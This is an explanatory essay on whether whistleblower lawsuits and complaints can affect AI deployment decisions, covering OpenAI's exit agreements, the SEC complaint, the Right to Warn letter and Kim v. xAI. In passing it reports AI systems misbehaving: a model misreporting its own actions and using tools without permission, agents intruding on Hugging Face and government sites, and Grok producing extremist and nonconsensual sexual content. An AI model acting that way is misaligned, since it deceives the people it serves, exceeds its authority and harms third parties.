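# Lawsuits and legal complaints by employees and whistleblowers as a check on what AI developers deploy

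## How an employee's legal complaint could reach a deployment decision

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train artificial intelligence models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Their employees work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer does, so they are often the first to notice problems, such as the model giving false accounts of its own actions or helping a user with something dangerous. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. In the past few years, some whistleblowers have taken what they knew to courts and government agencies, and lawmakers in California, the US Congress and the European Union have drafted rules to protect them.

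It is less clear what such complaints can do about the AI system itself. A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, expand, delay, restrict or withdraw a system, including its use inside the company. Whistleblower law mostly concerns whether the employer may punish the person who spoke up, so a complaint can succeed completely on that point while the system stays on sale.

### Who decides on a release

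OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published policy for models that could cause severe harm, sets out how the company makes deployment decisions. A panel of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which the policy says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse leadership's decisions. An ordinary employee can ask for a summary of the test results and report breaches of the policy through an internal channel, but has no vote on deployment.

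OpenAI can change this policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported such a rewrite in August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the same advisory group may review safety determinations, and the same board committee may oversee them.

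Objections raised inside a company sometimes stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

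Neither of these accounts mentions an employee lawsuit, nor does the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Nobody outside the company can say how much the researchers' objections mattered compared with these pressures. The episode does show that a release can stop without any employee going to court, so if a lawsuit precedes a delay in a later case, the sequence of events alone won't prove that the lawsuit caused it.

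Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving. By comparison, a defendant in a California court has 30 days just to respond to a complaint.

### From a warning to a verdict

Most American employees work "at will," which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids that reason. Whistleblower statutes add to the forbidden reasons.

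In an invented case, Nadia tests a homework chatbot for a developer in San Francisco. Two weeks before launch, she finds that it keeps voice recordings of children under 13 without their parents' consent, which she believes breaks federal privacy law. She tells her manager, who replies that the launch date stands. She then writes to the state attorney general. Ten days later, the company dismisses her and cites two missed deadlines.

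Nadia must first show that she made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law shields from reprisal because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. She reported a suspected breach of a statute to a supervisor and a public authority, and many whistleblower laws cover reports to either. Her belief only has to be reasonable, so she stays protected even if the company's lawyers later find an exception that made the recordings lawful. Her claim would be much weaker if she had posted on social media instead.

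Nadia can now bring a retaliation claim, a suit or complaint that the employer punished her for the disclosure. Many whistleblower statutes apply a contributing-factor test, which requires her to show that her report played some part in the dismissal. The ten-day gap helps her, and an email in which her manager complains about the attorney general would help more. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, usually by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary balance of probabilities. Her two missed deadlines would be a weak reason if colleagues who missed three kept their jobs. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that workers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that protects reports of fraud at public companies, need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Some other employment laws are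 stricter and require a worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

Suppose the jury finds for Nadia two years later. She receives back pay, her old job or money in place of it, damages for distress, and her lawyers' fees. The chatbot went on sale on schedule and has been recording children ever since, and no one asked the jury to decide whether the recordings were lawful.

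A court remedies the injury that the plaintiff proves, and Nadia's injury is the loss of her job. Even reinstatement would only return her to a job where she can raise concerns with managers who can overrule her.

### Four paths to the product

An employee's complaint could affect a release most directly through an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. In a retaliation case, a judge can order the company to rehire the employee, but blocking a release requires a claim that the release would breach a legal duty and that the breach would harm the plaintiff. An order after trial would come too late to stop a launch. To get one earlier, the plaintiff generally also has to persuade the judge that the claim will probably succeed and that money could not repair the damage. A coalition of nonprofit groups sought a similar order in November 2026, when it sued five developers in San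 Francisco to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite executives' past public remarks about catastrophic risk. An employee could add sworn testimony about test results, which may be more useful in such a suit than a separate claim by the employee.

A complaint can also inform a regulator, though its effect depends almost entirely on which regulator receives it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that first examines many federal retaliation complaints, can order an employer to reinstate a worker, but its power in such a case extends only to the employment. The attorney general Nadia wrote to is better placed, because federal law allows states to sue over breaches of children's online privacy and ask for an order covering the product.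 To affect deployment, then, a regulator needs authority over the AI system itself, staff who can judge technical evidence, and the will to act before or soon after release.

The third path is exposure. A complaint filed in court is normally a public document, and reporters can quote it the same day. If the case survives the first motions, it enters discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery may bring out internal warnings that no journalist could have obtained. Exposure works only if it reaches people managers care about, such as customers, investors or legislators, and it can work without a lawsuit. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who told the press in 2018 how his former firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles.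 He risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements. His account set off a series of federal inquiries, but the firm had used the data long before then.

Many employees never reach a public court because, when they joined the company, they signed a pre-dispute arbitration clause that sends later disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration has no jury, usually allows less discovery, and offers little right of appeal. The pleadings and the award normally stay private, so another employee with the same warning may never learn of the first case. Arbitration therefore closes off most of the third path. It limits the second path much less, because a private contract does not bind an agency that never signed it, and Congress has barred employers from forcing Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims into arbitration.

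Deterrence is the last path and the hardest to observe, since its successes are releases that never happened. Managers who expect legal consequences for ignoring or punishing a warning may take the next one more seriously. But retaliation law makes the company liable only for the punishment. If Nadia's manager launches the chatbot on schedule despite her warning but doesn't punish her, she has no retaliation claim. Damages are also small compared with the stakes of a release. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a $10 million verdict for a dismissed researcher would be less than 0.001% of that.

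Only liability for any harm it causes can deter the release itself. An employee's written warning can serve as evidence of that liability, because it makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't know about the risk. The warning helps only if the record survives, the injured person's lawyers find it, and some law makes the company pay for the harm. Retaliation law contributes by making employees feel safe enough to put more warnings in writing.

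### Gains without a victory

Three of the four paths can work even if the employee loses or never gets to trial. Scholars of law and society use the term "legal mobilisation" for using legal claims to change how an organisation behaves, whether or not the claimants win. Their work gives reasons to take such claims seriously, but also to doubt that an engineer acting alone can achieve much with one.

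Marc Galanter gave the main reason for doubt in his essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished repeat players, who go to court repeatedly over similar matters, from one-shotters, who go once. A repeat player writes the contract in advance, including any arbitration clause, knows the specialist lawyers and can withstand an occasional loss. It can also influence the rules by settling cases likely to set an unwelcome precedent and fighting those it expects to win. The one-shotter usually needs the money and takes the settlement. Over the years, the surviving precedents come to favour the repeat player, even if every judge is fair. A large AI developer closely fits Galanter's description of a repeat player, and a dismissed researcher is a very clear example of a one-shotter.

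Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994), by contrast, describes how lawsuits helped the American campaign for pay equity, in which workers in mostly female jobs claimed the same pay as men in different jobs of comparable worth. By the mid-1980s federal courts had largely rejected the legal theory, but the lawsuits had drawn press coverage, helped unions recruit and given employers a reason to negotiate. In Washington State a public employees' union lost its case on appeal in 1985 and within months had a settlement that raised its members' pay. McCann's evidence does not really contradict Gerald Rosenberg's argument in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts seldom bring about social change by themselves, since organised workers backed the pay-equity suits and added to the pressure from judges.

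Charles Epp turned that condition into a theory in *The Rights Revolution* (1998), which compares the United States, Britain, Canada and India to explain why rights litigation grew so much more in some of them. Epp attributes the difference to a support structure of lawyers, money and organisations able to carry case after case. Sympathetic judges and a bill of rights were not enough, since India had both and sustained litigation there remained limited. A support structure in effect gives the one-shotter some of the advantages of a repeat player. Whistleblowers at AI companies have parts of one. The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project back a federal bill for them, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But they have nothing like a union with thousands of members in the same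 position.

### Dangerous but legal

All of this assumes that the employee's disclosure is legally protected, which is the weakest assumption for many warnings about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that many existing protections focus on violations of the law. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking an obvious risk without breaking any law.

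In a variation on Nadia's case, the chatbot handles children's data properly, but in her tests it tells users that it has completed tasks it never attempted. OpenAI's researchers found roughly the same fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. Nadia thinks this fault could do real damage in a more capable version. She warns the same manager in the same words and loses her job ten days later. Her lawyer now has to name the law that she reasonably believed the company was breaking. If there is none, her claim fails at the first step under most statutes, and the jury never hears about the missed deadlines.

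Lawyers deal with this by recasting a safety concern as a violation that existing law covers. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who represent whistleblowers, list the available laws in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). General state laws may cover a report of fraud or deceptive practices, and Sarbanes-Oxley may cover an employee of a publicly traded company who reports securities fraud. So if the company has falsely advertised the chatbot as reliable, or told investors untruthfully that it tests every model thoroughly, Nadia can report that. But her case then depends on what the company told customers or shareholders, so it is harder to bring against a developer that promises little. Coverage can also depend on whether the developer is publicly traded, which has little to do with safety. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported,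 Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, while OpenAI had postponed its own until the following year.

One argument for protecting only reports of illegality is that a court can judge them against the law. Competent researchers disagree about how dangerous a given model is, and judges would have to settle those disagreements if the law protected every sincere worry. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless suggest that policymakers consider covering more than illegality, borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. A compromise is to protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when the employer has broken no law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses that phrase, but it was still pending in Congress in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500.

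## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

In 2024, OpenAI employees tried to recast their safety concerns as a securities law issue. No statute prohibited OpenAI from releasing a risky model, but the contracts that kept its staff from talking about one were easier to challenge legally.

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the company's exit agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. The secrecy made the clause more effective because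 outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

OpenAI also rushed people to sign, and in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, the company changed its threat and wrote that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can cash in their shares. He would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

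Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. TIME put the equity he risked at about $2 million. In a forum thread that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be free to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He added that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. His refusal therefore left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but not to reveal the confidential information behind it.

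OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Four days later, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Vox published company documents signed by Altman and other executives. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. That exception is probably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

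No court therefore had to decide whether the threat was lawful. It may not have been, because a contract normally binds only if each side gives the other something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. The company could have replied that its holding company's incorporation papers made the equity conditional from the start. One commenter in the forum thread suggested funding a lawsuit instead of compensating Kokotajlo, since a precedent would also protect people who left later. OpenAI avoided the risk of such a precedent by withdrawing the clause before anyone sued, much as Galanter's repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose.

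### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published twelve days after OpenAI backed down, addressed the other things that kept employees quiet. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

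The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill that gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. Whistleblower law didn't help much, because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
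2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it leaves the employee to judge when the other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, separated trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the system, from other confidential material, such as internal discussions and safety information with no competitive value.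 This distinction makes the request narrower than it looks, because an employee can describe a skipped safety test without explaining how to build the model.

OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. As evidence of its caution, it cited its voice tool Voice Engine and its video model Sora, both of which it was already keeping from wide release. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, welcomed the end of the exit clause but warned that employees could still fear being fired and sued for damages. He added that the contracts employees signed on joining had historically put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality.

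The signatories did not ask OpenAI to delay or withdraw any particular model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. That is a fair criticism of the letter as a warning, though the signatories were partly protesting confidentiality terms. The coverage did mention one release, a test of an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was well over a year old by then. Microsoft at first disputed the details of that test.

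### The complaint and Rule 21F-17

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Their lawyers followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July 2024, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. The Washington Post obtained both documents from a congressional source and published the story on 13 July.

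The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, which includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a communication. The main exception is for information obtained through the legal representation of a client.

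The rule protects a report to the SEC only if it concerns a possible breach of securities law, so a warning about a dangerous model qualifies only if the company may also have misled investors. Challenging the contract is easier than making such a report. A clause that forbids all criticism, with no exemption for the SEC, also forbids reports of securities fraud, so it may break the rule whatever the employee wants to say. This let people who were worried about safety bring a case without showing that any model release was illegal.

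Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret, even where the agreements broke securities law. They also had to waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

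The rule applies to any "person", which includes private companies, so OpenAI's lack of listed shares in 2024 was a weak defence. Federal law also forbids misleading investors in private shares as well as public ones. The SEC (2023) had already used the rule against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. For about three years, Monolith had made some departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. Its agreements expressly allowed them to file claims with government agencies, but the SEC found that the waiver still impeded whistleblowing. Monolith agreed to stop and paid $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings. OpenAI was alleged to have made employees sign a very similar waiver.

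Some lawyers dispute whether the SEC had the power to write such a broad rule, because the statute behind it is narrower. The National Law Review found one decision that rejected this objection, from a federal trial court in New York, but it would not bind a court in California, where OpenAI is based. The question of listed shares may also no longer matter if OpenAI lists its shares. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). It later postponed the listing.

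As of December 2026 there is no public record of what the SEC did with the complaint. The agency generally keeps its inquiries confidential unless it brings charges, so it may have closed an investigation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened one. On 1 August 2024 Senator Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned on whistleblowing, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often employees had asked permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023 (Grassley 2024). He later introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

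### What a confidentiality clause can still forbid

An employee who reports to the government may also fear a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality contracts cannot collect extra damages or lawyers' fees from the employee under the Act. According to Whistleblower Network News, the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers cited the immunity alongside Rule 21F-17.

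The immunity is broader than the SEC rule because it covers reports of suspected violations of any law, but it has the same weakness when a danger breaks no law. Suppose Nadia, the tester in the earlier example, has a spreadsheet showing that the chatbot stores children's recordings. She can send it in confidence to the state attorney general without liability under trade-secret law. If the company has assured investors that it obeys privacy law, she can also send it to the SEC, and the company may not use its confidentiality clause to stop her. Neither rule helps if she gives the spreadsheet to a journalist or an outside research group. And if the chatbot merely lies about finishing its tasks, breaking no law she can name, the immunity may not cover even a confidential report to an official.

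This limit still matters at OpenAI. In autumn 2026 the company parted ways with three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes its claim that they had acted "outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly gave confidential information to an independent AI safety organisation. The 2024 signatories had asked companies to let employees take concerns to this kind of organisation. The information the researchers shared isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether they protected trade secrets or had tried other channels first.

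Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in response. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. They could not order him to do either.

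### What developers have promised since

Some developers have made written promises to their staff. In October 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which gives employees an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith. In the same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised that people would be free to disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause.

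Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement comes close to the first request in the open letter. Both companies' hotlines, however, send reports to the company itself, while the signatories also wanted an anonymous route to regulators and independent experts. A company can rewrite its policy, and an employee who relies on it may have to persuade a court that it was binding.

Better contracts also do not prevent dismissal on other grounds. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger laws, describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied any link to her objections. She denies the accusation.

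### Contracts changed, but no known release did

The press deserves most of the credit for the new exit terms. OpenAI backed down six days after Vox's first report and more than five weeks before the lawyers' letter to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute the change to media coverage and say the law offered little protection. The coverage worked quickly partly because it angered OpenAI's own employees, who held the same kind of equity and whom the company needed to keep. The open letter added demands and a public argument for protecting people who warn about dangers that are not illegal. A senator used the complaint to put specific questions to the company, but neither OpenAI nor the SEC has publicly said that it led to any further change in the company's contracts.

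The new terms gave former employees more freedom to speak. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court declaration, according to Fortune (2025). Under the old exit agreement, a remark like that could have put a former employee's equity at risk.

There is no public evidence that any of this delayed, restricted or withdrew a model. The model most likely to be affected was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, four days before the Vox report. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post account in which employees said the company had squeezed its safety testing to meet the launch date. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts, make the company tell staff about their rights, fine it for each improper agreement and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy. They did not ask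 for any action on GPT-4o. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the complaint was "not about halting or destroying the development of AI".

OpenAI did change one product in the week it backed down on its exit agreements. It suspended Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson alleged that the company had copied her voice even though she had refused permission. Unlike the employees, she was objecting to the product itself.

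## Kim v. xAI, a dismissed engineer's suit under California law

Devin Kim says in his lawsuit that xAI fired him for warning about its chatbot, Grok. Such cases are more common than ones like the SEC complaint, which was about contracts and which the agency could act on without anyone losing a job. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Kim's side, in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026. No court has tested the allegations.

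### Kim's account

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He had worked at Amazon and then at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, where he led a project on detecting harmful content. At xAI he built the platform that thousands of workers later used to collect training data and evaluate models. The company promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

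He alleges that his warnings began that month. After xAI released an image generator for Grok, he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give users workable guidance on bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. Kim alleges that Ba said "AI safety is useless" and "AI will kill us all anyway".

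From June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. Kim says he told Ba that it did, and that he and others advised adding guardrails before the release of the next model, Grok 4. On 8 July Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed "deprecated code" and the extremist views of X users, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*. Kim says the company had tried to counter the model's bias with clumsy instructions instead of fixing its training. Musk announced the release of Grok 4 on 9 July, despite a scandal of roughly the kind Kim says he had warned about.

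Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent a report on discrimination in the model to xAI's legal department, with a copy to Ba. On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk on the project, which he and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Later that night, Kim says, Hendrycks told him that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

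Kim's most serious allegation about a release, made in one short paragraph, is that around August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that EU rules required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim says Musk "ultimately had to intervene" but doesn't say what Musk did. He also doesn't identify the EU rule, the tests or the alleged false statements. If Musk insisted on the tests, this is the only point in the story where someone changed a deployment decision, and it required the head of the company. At the time, the European Commission could not yet fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models.

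### From a safety worry to a suspected violation

Kim's main claim rests on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, says the statute for many years protected only reports to government agencies. It now also covers reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Ba, Musk and the head of legal all seem to qualify. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) quotes the statute as applying "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This clause matters a great deal to safety researchers, because an employer could otherwise argue that they were only doing their job when they reported a fault.

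The harder requirement to meet is that Kim had reasonable cause to believe the information he reported disclosed a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. European law does not count, so the Grok Code 1 allegation cannot support this claim by itself. His lawyers point to three areas of American law, some of which fit what he reported better than others.

Kim's lawyers cite a federal criminal statute on weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), which forbids giving someone information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. The complaint describes the statute more loosely, as covering users whose violent plans xAI "had reason to know" about. Kim's lawyers don't identify any such user or any occasion when Grok gave usable instructions. Kim doesn't have to be right about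 the law, but a judge can still ask what made his belief reasonable.

The discrimination theory has stronger factual support, since Kim had tested the model and written up the results, but it relies on a statute that imposes no specific duty on private developers. Section 11549.63 of the Government Code declares that no individual or group "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. That statement is part of the legislature's findings in a 2024 act on how state agencies use generative AI. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act does bind private businesses, but it generally requires intentional discrimination, and the complaint does not cite it.

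Consumer protection law fits Kim's case best. California's Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbid businesses from misrepresenting what they sell. If xAI was telling customers that Grok was safe and unbiased while its own engineer's tests showed otherwise, it was already breaking the law. But the complaint quotes no advertisement, and the warnings it recounts are about Grok's behaviour, not xAI's marketing. An employee doesn't have to name the right statute when speaking to a manager, but the information he reports must point to a violation. Kim may have to show that he already had the company's public claims in mind in 2025, before he had lawyers who could suggest them.

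Kim also says he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. Safety researchers naturally make such predictions, because their job is to find dangers before they materialise, but a prediction fits the statute awkwardly. Kim relies on section 1102.5(b), which protects information that "discloses a violation". The next subdivision protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, so the legislature could have used similar wording in (b) if it had wanted to cover future violations. Kim's lawyers can answer that a law meant to get problems corrected internally makes little sense if employees must wait until the harm has happened, for example until Grok has helped somebody build a bomb.

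The company has the stronger argument on the wording. Kim would be safest relying on what he says was already true in the summer of 2025, mainly that Grok discriminated and that xAI was selling it as fair. His warnings about biological weapons concern the largest potential harm but are the most likely to fall outside the statute. He might try the subdivision on refusals. One sentence of the complaint mentions a "protected refusal to participate in violations", but he describes no task that he refused.

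### Proving why Ba fired him

If Kim's disclosures qualify, the contributing-factor test in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code applies, as in Nadia's case. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a worker can win without proving that the employer's stated reason was false. A second claim, under section 98.6, adds a presumption of retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of the protected activity. Kim's August report and September briefing both fall within that window.

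Ba fired Kim one working day after the briefing and shortly before the planned demonstration. Kim says he was told the reason was that the safety project was "not working out", which directly connects the dismissal to the safety work. xAI could reply that managers routinely close disappointing projects and that Ba was judging the quality of the research. It would then have to explain why Ba fired Kim instead of reassigning him, since by Kim's account much of the company used his tools every day.

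The case on this point may depend on two witnesses. Ba left xAI in February 2026, Mint reports, and now teaches at the University of Toronto, so he has no job at xAI to protect. Hendrycks heard part of the dismissal meeting and can testify about the shifting reasons. But he also leads the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, and xAI's lawyers would ask him about that.

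Kim also brings a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a tort that California judges developed as an exception to at-will employment. The employee must show that the dismissal violated a fundamental policy set out in a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's supreme court let an inspector sue after he objected to his employer shipping defective aircraft parts, because federal aviation regulations expressed a policy of protecting the flying public. Part of Kim's claim repeats the alleged Labor Code violations and will succeed or fail with them.

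The other part also relies on section 11549.63, whose vagueness may hurt Kim less here. The legislature wrote that generative AI "necessitates proactive guardrails" against risks that include bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If a court accepted that sentence as a fundamental policy, an engineer who warned about a dangerous model could have a claim even if the developer had broken no specific rule. That would partly fill the gap for dangers that are legal. A judge may well refuse, because the sentence, unlike an aviation regulation, does not require anyone to do anything. Kim cannot use SB 53, California's newer law on advanced AI models, because it took effect after his dismissal.

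### Relief, and its distance from Grok

Kim seeks lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages, his lawyers' fees, and a declaration that the practices he describes were unlawful. He also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. The statute adds a civil penalty for each act of retaliation, but the maximum, which Shouse Law Group gives as $10,000, is trivial for a company of xAI's size.

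Kim does not ask the court to change Grok, require new safety tests or restrict a release. He also does not request reinstatement, though he asked Musk for it on the night he lost his job. His lawyers did request any other relief the court thinks proper, but a judge is very unlikely to use that standard phrase to order changes to Grok. The declaration he seeks would not order xAI to do anything. It could address Grok itself if the judge read "practices" to include the chatbot's alleged discrimination, but it would more probably cover only the dismissal.

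One of Kim's claims rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful practice, such as misleading customers about what a chatbot can safely do. Kim uses the law only to challenge his own dismissal. He would have had trouble using it against misleading advertisements, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the practice, and Kim lost his salary because Ba fired him. A customer who had paid for Grok would be better placed to ask for such an order, and the state attorney general could seek one without having lost anything.

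Kim's suit may be more useful to other people suing over Grok. In the months after he left, the chatbot generated sexual images of people, including minors, without their consent, which led to lawsuits and official investigations in several countries. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) presented his suit in the context of that controversy. Kim's December 2024 complaint about thin safety resources came just after xAI released Grok's image generator, so a victim's lawyers could cite it to argue that the company had notice. It would be modest evidence, because he describes a general complaint and doesn't claim to have warned about sexual images. xAI might also resist handing over his August 2025 report by arguing that he sent it to the company's lawyers for advice.

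### Three days before the share offering

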